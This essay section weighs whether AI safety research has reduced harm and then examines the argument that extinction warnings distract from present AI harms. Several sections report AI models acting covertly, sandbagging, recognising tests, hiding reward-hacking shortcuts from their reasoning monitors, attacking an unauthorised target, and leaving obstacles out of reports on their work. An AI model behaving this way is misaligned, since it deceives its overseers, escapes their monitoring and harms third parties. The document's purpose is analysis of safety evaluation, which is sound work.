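Publicity seems to have mattered less in a study of health-care software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated a high cost as a sign of great need. But black patients received about $1,800 less care a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The program therefore ranked black patients as healthier than they were.

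Only 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected were black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would be 46.5% without the bias. If the number of places stayed the same, about 29 in every 100 would go to sicker patients instead.

Researchers measured racial bias in a program sold by Optum by comparing black and white patients with the same score and counting how many more chronic conditions the black patients had. Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 extra conditions, according to a news report reposted by Ethical Psychology. The researchers trained a new version to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, HealthExec reported. The number of extra conditions fell to about 8,000, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

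These figures come from running programs on past patients' records, so they don't show that anybody received better care. No public record seems to exist of how many health systems installed a corrected version or whether more black patients then got help. This would be fairly easy to find out, because hospitals already record who receives extra care.

Unlike Gender Shades, the paper did not name the product or its maker. Eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the results for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The researchers had taken their findings to the maker, Optum, and were already working with the company on a fix when the story broke. Private contact was enough to start the repair, although press coverage may have helped to keep it going. The repair also suited Optum, which could offer the same customers a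 more accurate product. A company will probably cooperate less if a finding implies that it should sell less.

The 2026 paper *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied a single program at one medical centre and warned that the result might not apply elsewhere. Optum's analysis largely resolves this doubt for its product. Other companies' products may have the same fault, and the researchers offered to help remove it for free, according to the health research foundation NIHCM.

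More recent research could make such errors easier to catch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a tool for finding bias in the data that developers use to train a program. The researchers applied it to the same problem, using records from 1,024 patients, half of them black and half white. These records were only 3% of the available data, but they were enough to identify whether total costs, avoidable costs or the number of active chronic conditions was the least biased measure of need. A hospital could run this kind of check before it relied on a program. However, the researchers tested AEquity on existing datasets and did not follow a product in use at hospitals.

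Independent checks matter because doctors may not notice that a program is failing. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before independent researchers had evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the software had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they cannot work out such rates from experience. The study found a danger that ordinary use had not revealed, but patients benefited only if their hospitals then changed or replaced the software.

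### Training a model not to act covertly

For advanced AI, the nearest equivalent to these repairs is an experiment published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. It concerned covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. A model might lie about what it has done or do badly on a test on purpose.

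Researchers wrote a set of principles against covert actions and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about those principles before acting. They then tested both models in more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they strengthened them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models becoming better at recognising tests.

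Suppose that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that o3 recognised no tests before the training. Test recognition could then explain the whole fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model recognised about 97% of tests. If it recognised half, its rate of covert action when it didn't recognise a test would be 0.8%, about a sixteenth of the original rate. So the training probably made o3 more honest, unless o3 had learned to recognise nearly every test.

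A low measured rate stops being reassuring as models improve. If a model recognises 99% of tests, a measured rate of 0.4% could mean a true rate of 40%.

### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Google has reported a case in which training made a model look better as its behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes a test without solving the problem. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

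Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As a rough estimate, if the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

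Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. But the runs were small experiments, and Google did not use the one with the penalty to build any product.

The finding supports changing training so that it doesn't reward or punish a model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa cited the finding as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving reasoning out of training rewards and penalties is useful to every developer that reads models' reasoning to catch misconduct, and it takes less effort than most safety measures because developers only have to refrain from something. It preserves a way to notice cheating but doesn't make cheating rarer.

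Study also may not be enough. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

### Three OpenAI models in autumn 2026

OpenAI's recent models show how quickly a good test result can stop being informative. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI built a test of whether models stay within the limits of a task. It gave them difficult hacking exercises and hid an extra target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

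A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical standard. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Both figures apply outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there.

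In a statement quoted by the AI publication Transformer, Apollo Research warned that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI admitted that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it secretly underperformed. Six days after publishing its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

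On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*. The decision came after internal tests in which the model acted deceptively, did things without the user's permission and failed to report its actions accurately. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had presented a closely related model as a success at staying within its limits.

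Still, the cancellation is the clearest recent case of safety testing changing what a company did. It is a real instance of the earlier example, a study that can stop a release. Researchers found a problem, and the company kept the product off the market at some loss to itself. OpenAI did this voluntarily, since it chose the tests and the standard, and nobody outside the company could have made it apply them.

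The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and the safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) analysed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, give mixed results:

| Behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Most other alignment tests | About the same |
| Leaving known obstacles out of reports on its work | More often in two tests |
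| Signs that it knows it is in a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Resisting attempts to get round its safeguards | Worse at first, then partly repaired |

A model might not tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file that prevented it from finishing a job. This dishonesty is less dramatic than attacking another company's computers, but the user may then trust incomplete work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. This is a small example of a test leading to a repair, at least for people who use Codex.

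The model took fewer improper actions but also showed more awareness of tests, so it may have become better behaved or better at noticing when it is being tested. OpenAI can't easily tell which from its tests, and reading the model's reasoning now helps less because the model is better at evading the monitors. Mowshowitz thinks developers should assume that, unless something changes, future versions will always know when they are in a test. He accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, "for now".

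Mowshowitz also argues that similar alignment scores mean developers are falling behind, since tests become more misleading as models improve. A simpler reason to agree with him is that each failure can do more damage when a model is more capable, even if it misbehaves only as often as the previous one. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for helping AI improve itself, and it meets the more serious "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

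### Whether anybody is safer

Several of these studies changed test results or company decisions, and the face-analysis audits changed both:

| Case | Did the behaviour become rarer in tests? | Did a company change its practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Yes, on the audited task | Yes, with new versions and later withdrawals |
| Choosing patients | Yes, on past records | Optum worked on a fix, but its adoption is unclear |
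| Covert actions | Yes, though partly because models may have recognised the tests | The experiment did not show this |
| Penalty on reasoning | No, and cheating became harder to see | Google avoids such penalties |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Some behaviours did and others became commoner | Yes, OpenAI added instructions to Codex |

None of these cases includes a measurement of harm before and after the change. Harm may still have fallen. Microsoft's software almost certainly misclassified fewer darker-skinned women after the repair, unless people used it more than ten times as much, and a model that OpenAI never released cannot have harmed customers. But these are inferences, and the link between a change and less harm is weaker in other cases. More accurate face recognition could increase harm if more police forces buy it as a result.

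Those studies had two advantages over research on advanced AI, so their results do not show that study works only on present harms. The products were already in use, so researchers could measure the fault itself, and the face-analysis software could not recognise an audit and behave differently. Researchers studying advanced AI have to predict how a system will behave in situations that have not happened yet, and the system may detect that it is being tested.

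A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that safety research is working, though people sometimes argue that they prove it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that research has halved the yearly risk of catastrophe, from 2% to 1%, or that it has done nothing. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97% if the research worked and 94% if it did not. After three such years, the probability that it worked should rise from 50% to only 51%. Even if the research might have cut the yearly risk from 20% to 10%, the probability should rise to only 59%.

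The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence that research has reduced the risk if earlier models were too limited to cause one, because then none would have happened whatever researchers did. Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it, so anyone looking back will find that it hasn't happened. For the same reasons, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against warnings of one.

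Smaller failures are more informative because there are enough of them to count. If developers had to report every case in which an agent exceeded its permission, researchers could compare cases per million tasks before and after a change in training. As Google's figures show, they would also have to check that developers had not just become worse at noticing such cases.

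## What does the distraction argument say, and does it go through?

People who make the distraction argument fear that warnings of catastrophe use up the money and political attention needed to track small failures. Counting these failures costs money, and legislators would have to make companies report them. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Price, who criticizes the editorial, quotes its comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

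Some critics think AI companies use warnings about AI to distract the public on purpose, while others believe the warnings are sincere. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims may hide the real dangers "whether intentionally or not". A warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it draws attention away from harms such as fraud, so the argument depends on the effects of warnings, not the motives behind them.

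### Four versions of the complaint

Critics use the word "distraction" for at least four effects. The simplest is that warnings crowd out other subjects. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but there are "1,000 other things" to worry about that are already going to happen, including the effect on jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and fears nobody will be able to discuss this if the panic is all about extinction.

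Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots"), made a similar complaint in 2024. She said that talk of existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes her as also calling the threat very unlikely. She and Mollick therefore disagree about whether the danger deserves any attention.

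Warnings about AI may also advertise it. Ball suggests that alarm can be "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with venture capitalists adding billions after every warning. He thinks the resulting concentration of power is highly dangerous. Warnings could enrich and empower these companies even if newspapers covered deepfakes and fraud as much as before.

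Timnit Gebru's main complaint is about who sets the agenda. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she told Democracy Now! that company leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related complaint about "narrative capture", in which journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do.

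Finally, warnings may steer the law towards systems that do not exist yet. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that this happened in Europe. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. In his account, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes until companies turned the conversation to future threats. He thinks this strategy is new because AI companies talk up a danger of their own making, whereas tobacco companies demanded more evidence and the nuclear industry played down the danger.

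### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made these complaints in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and six co-authors, most of them philosophers, turned them into one explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - more hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
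   - political leaders focus their proposed laws on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

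Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and 2023 open letters. The paper discloses this, but an organisation that issues warnings has an interest in finding that they do no harm.

The reconstruction also makes the argument too easy to defeat. Premise 1 is false if any of the four effects is missing, but a critic needs only one effect that is large enough. Mollick's version, in which warnings crowd out other subjects, is not among the four.

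Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about AI caused this growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed other people at the same time. The dates support this explanation, since ChatGPT came out four months before the letter calling for a pause.

The sums are much larger now, but the cause is no clearer. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 came about two months after Coxon's posts, though the company also had products that customers wanted. In early November, Gebru suggested that companies had been amplifying their warnings before selling shares to the public, and were now using them as an excuse not to sell. Anthropic sold shares soon afterwards, so it was not using the warnings as that excuse. The theory is still hard to test, because it can explain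 both a share sale and the lack of one.

Marcus has a better case if he looks further back. Gebru pointed out that several of AI's rich backers, including Elon Musk, have talked about their fear of AI for as long as they have been involved in it. In 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. That December he helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what others might build. Fear of AI therefore helped create one of the companies now racing to build it, and a comparison of funding before and after ChatGPT would not show this.

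But extra money for AI doesn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms, and some of it could pay for work on them. It could also increase those harms by paying for more data centres and more products released too early. Marcus may be right about that, but that is a different objection from the distraction argument.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent among those warning of AI catastrophe, but note that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They add that rich industries usually dominate discussions of how to regulate them. Tobacco and energy companies did this while playing down the risks, so an industry hardly needs to talk of catastrophe to gain such influence.

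Events in September 2026 favour the critics more than anything in the paper does, because AI executives were prominent in them and got a form of self-regulation. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, President Trump and executives including Musk, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

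Warnings probably contributed to the UN briefing, since its subject was risk. Their part in the White House agreement is less clear. Trump praised the industry's size and America's lead, which would have brought the executives to the White House even without the warnings. But he spoke three weeks after Coxon's posts, when there was more demand for rules of some kind. The same alarm led Senator Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development, which would cost the companies far more than voluntary standards. Gebru will have been right about regulatory capture if the voluntary standards replace binding law.

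In 2024 Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable". Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies worry about present harms to their reputation. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This is weak evidence, because a company might welcome vague talk of a distant danger and still fear a specific complaint from its own staff.

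The linguist Emily Bender still thinks AI companies are creating a diversion. She told the BBC that they are saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab republished her remarks in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face gives critics a more concrete example. Many news reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball argues that calling the model rogue shifts responsibility from the company to its software. Gebru and her co-authors made the same objection to the phrase "powerful digital minds" in 2023.

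Ball and Mitchell are right that OpenAI's security was poor, but the missing safeguards explain only how the agents got out, not why they attacked anyone. After a factory fire, investigators want to know both what ignited and who disabled the sprinklers. A report's wording can hide who was responsible for the missing safeguards, though here it would be hiding blame for something that has already happened.

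The paper's political examples are out of date. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Newsom's 2024 decisions to sign bills on deepfakes and veto SB 1047. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That September, Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks from advanced models.

Neither change proves that warnings about catastrophic risks drew attention away from present harms. Revoking the order also removed its rules for the most powerful models. California's legislators passed a law on catastrophic risks and also one on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed two weeks later.

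Kayser-Bril's European example also depends on timing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act "a few months later". He may be referring to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. If so, many other things could have changed her mind in that time, including lobbying unrelated to extinction.

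The sociologist Alex Hanna gave a smaller example in May 2026 on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her podcast with Bender. She complained that Sanders, at an event on AI, mentioned actual harms, such as those from data centres, only in asides. It isn't clear that he would otherwise have held an event about data centres, and he may have been using public interest in extinction to bring them up.

### Is attention a fixed sum?

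Even if all four effects exist, they do not necessarily cause distraction. Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not zero-sum, so one subject can gain attention without another losing it. AI might cause a catastrophe in many ways, and people who worry about one may start to notice other problems. Price asks why anyone should have to choose. Governments have to regulate both kinds of risk, and decisions they make now may limit what they can do later. Price was once academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has an interest here too, but plenty of people with no such connection care about both.

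People rarely make this complaint about other pairs of dangers. Hardly anyone accuses campaigners against drunk driving of distracting the public from speeding, because people who are angry about one are usually angry about the other. Extinction from AI may seem different because many critics don't believe the danger is real. If a hospital's managers spent their meetings discussing a ghost in the basement, the doctors would be right to call it a distraction from infections, even if the managers extended the meetings to cover both.

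Mitchell and Mollick differ in how seriously they take the danger of extinction. If extinction is as unlikely as Mitchell believes, time spent on it is largely wasted, even if it takes no time away from present harms. Mollick thinks the danger deserves some worry, so his complaint is about proportion. Someone who considers extinction a real possibility has no reason to accept Mitchell's version of the argument until they hear why she thinks it so unlikely. Her version depends mostly on those reasons, because calling the subject a distraction doesn't show that the danger is small.

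Price's rule is that people who dismiss a possible catastrophe need very strong grounds, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as they sounded. This is a good reply to people who want no discussion of extinction at all. It doesn't answer Mollick, because a danger can be worth taking seriously even if it shouldn't get most of the headlines.

Attention is also easy to measure badly. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in a month, 60 of them on present harms. After a prominent warning they publish 200, of which 80 are on present harms. The share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number has risen by a third. If the spread of AI would have raised the number to 100 without the warning, the warning reduced coverage of present harms by 20 articles. If the number would have stayed at 60, the warning increased it by 20. Critics tend to cite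 the falling share and their opponents the rising number, but measuring the warning's effect requires comparing the coverage of present harms with what it would have been without the warning.

Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on evidence that interest in present harms has held steady or grown over time. That evidence comes largely from one December 2023 blog post, which looked at policies, internet searches and funding. They also concede that warnings may cause some distraction, though not a significant amount. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce that risk.

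### Money, hearings and careers

Critics make a stronger argument when they point to limited time and money than when they claim that people can worry about only one thing. Concern can grow, but a parliamentary committee that holds 20 hearings a year has to give up one to discuss superintelligence, unless it adds another. A foundation can spend each grant only once, and a researcher who spends five years on alignment can't spend them investigating software that decides who gets welfare payments. Price concedes that time and money are finite, though he thinks this is a reason for the two communities to work together more.

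Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the distraction argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously, but believe that the people who concentrate on them receive "outsized resources" and unusual access to politicians. In 2022, for example, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

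A senator employs few technology advisers, so each position is valuable. But the example shows only that the funder had access, not what the adviser recommended or whether someone more interested in present harms would otherwise have had the job.

Suppose warnings about AI persuade 100 people to work on AI safety, of whom 10 would otherwise have worked on present harms. Research on present harms has then lost only 10 people. If the same warnings also lead 15 others to work on present harms, that research has a net gain of five. Likewise, a large budget for AI safety is weak evidence of distraction unless one knows where the money would otherwise have gone.

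Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, always puts future risks ahead of present harms. Suppose a grant could either save 1,000 lives now or lower the chance of extinction by one in 10 million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the second option saves 800 lives on average, so the first is better. If we also count a trillion people who might live in the future, the second saves more than 100,000, and almost nothing done for people today could match that. Loi and colleagues add that the one in 10 million would be a guess, and that violations of basic rights shouldn't be part of such a calculation at all.

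This is a serious objection to putting a longtermist in charge of the whole budget. It has less force against warnings in general, because many people who fear extinction are simply afraid for people already alive. Jones calculated that spending a lot to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that longtermism suits companies because extinction doesn't threaten their profits. They reason that profits will continue if AI stays under control, and that if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to care about losing them. But the policies proposed to prevent extinction do threaten profits. A ban on superintelligence would probably cost the leading companies much more than a rule against biased hiring software.

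### The same charge in reverse

People who fear extinction sometimes make the same accusation against their critics. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, calls the complaint itself a distraction "from the real issue of possible extinction". It argues that extinction would affect everyone, that preparing for it takes more effort, and that laws against present harms already exist while few rules cover extinction-level threats.

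Where the next hour of work should go depends on whether the work would help, as well as on how many people are at risk. Laws also protect people only if somebody enforces them, and Gebru's complaint is that companies want to escape liability under existing laws.

The reverse charge needs the same kind of evidence as the original. Its supporters would have to show that legislators or researchers neglected catastrophic risks because people were talking about bias, and the forum post doesn't show this. Company interests don't settle the matter either, because some executives have found it convenient to dismiss talk of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues name Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said current problems deserved full attention and doubted the futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the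 UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Strict rules for the most advanced models could have hurt both companies.

Both charges weaken if work on one kind of harm also reduces the other. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four sceptics, suggests that refocusing on present concerns could also counter long-term risks. Brauner and Chan, who take the danger of extinction seriously, make a similar point in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Loi and colleagues describe a possible connection, where human rights violations weaken democracies and the weakened democracies fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They admit the need for more empirical research on the relative neglect of such routes to disaster. Price calls the quarrel between the two sides a "wholly unnecessary distraction".

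### What would have to be observed

The four versions need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

| Version | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings crowd out present harms | People who hear a warning care less about present harms, or funders, reporters and committees drop them to work on future risks | Concern and resources for present harms hold up or rise compared with what would have happened without the warnings |
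| Warnings advertise AI | Investors or customers spend more because of a warning, and the extra money weakens efforts against present harms | Money follows new products and sales, whether or not anyone is giving warnings |
| Warnings let company leaders set the agenda | Executives gain access as alarm grows, other groups lose it, and the resulting rules suit the companies | Executives have as much access when nobody is alarmed, or alarm leads to rules that they oppose |
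| Warnings steer law towards future systems | Legislators drop or weaken bills on present harms because they have turned to future AI | They pass as many laws on present harms as they would have done anyway |

Researchers can test part of the first version by showing a warning to some people and not to others, as a team in Zurich has done. They can't assign warnings at random to parliaments or investors, so for the other versions they have to compare similar bills, companies or countries, or find records of why somebody dropped a bill or moved a grant.

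## Do warnings of extinction make people less worried about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report an experiment that their Zurich team ran three times in 2024, with 10,800 people in all. Reading about an AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about the harms AI does now.

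Participants answered online through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All lived in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

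Everyone then rated how seriously they took various effects of AI, but the questions changed over time. In February, 3,000 Americans rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this wording confused how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. So in May they asked 3,000 new people, half of them British, how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. In June, 4,800 Americans answered all three kinds of question.

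The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
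|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

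The −0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, though the difference narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). In June, the same measure rose slightly. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and each person rated every statement about present harms instead of one picked at random. Still, chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two results, and their simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points.

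The experiments show that any effect of warnings on concern about present harms is probably small, but not that there is none. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that in June the true fall in concern was unlikely to exceed 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point measures. Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* she says only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

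People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if catastrophe includes the end of humanity. Perhaps they weren't using the scale to compare the sizes of disasters.

In February, headlines about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. The rise was 0.18, about two-thirds as large as the rise for catastrophe. This is the opposite of what distraction would produce. But the headlines may only have made AI seem more powerful in general, as critics who call the warnings a kind of advertising would expect.

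### What the experiments leave out

A questionnaire that asks about biased decisions reminds people of them, so someone thinking only about extinction can still give bias a high score. The worry about distraction is that nobody will bring up bias without such a prompt. An open question, such as what concerns people most about AI, would test this better than a list of harms to rate.

Participants in the experiments could also give every danger the highest rating, so they did not have to choose among dangers as a voter with one vote or an editor with one front page must. The experiments added headlines about catastrophe to whatever participants had already read that week. In a newspaper, such a story may replace one about deepfakes, leaving readers less informed about them.

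Participants, who were members of the public, read five short texts and answered questions soon afterwards. Months of coverage could have a larger effect if each story adds to the last, or a smaller one if people get used to the warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the result counts against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but notes that it does not show how warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

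*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the evidence when it says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". The post usefully points out that Hoes described fears of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she publicised the paper. She evidently had no wish to vindicate the people issuing the warnings, which is a reason to trust her finding. But she did not study parliaments or foundations, so the finding can't be assumed to apply to them.

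### The polls of September 2026

Coxon's resignation exposed far more people to many more warnings than any experiment could, and pollsters soon asked about it. The first poll was *Politico*'s, for which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's posts. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

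Those figures hardly support the headline of Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), since the most common of the three answers was "moderate" and 22% saw a very small risk or none. But about half believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. More people wanted to pause development (48%) than to continue it (31%).

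Later polls also asked about nearer harms, and people were worried about those too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and were also concerned about jobs. They wanted development to slow down but not to stop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports on a poll of 2,140 adults taken on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, was still that self-driving trucks would take his job.

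Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) is the most useful of these polls. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Unlike the experiments, which used rating scales, it also asked respondents to choose which of two threats concerned them more. In response, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

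The question separates people using AI to harm humanity from AI acting autonomously, and either danger can be present or future. Using AI to make a biological weapon is an example of the first, though that danger lies mostly in the future, while an agent breaking into another company's computers is an example of the second and has already happened. The answers suggest that people are more afraid of other people than of machines. They don't show that a majority puts present harms above future ones, so they don't quite address the distraction argument.

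### Before and after the warnings

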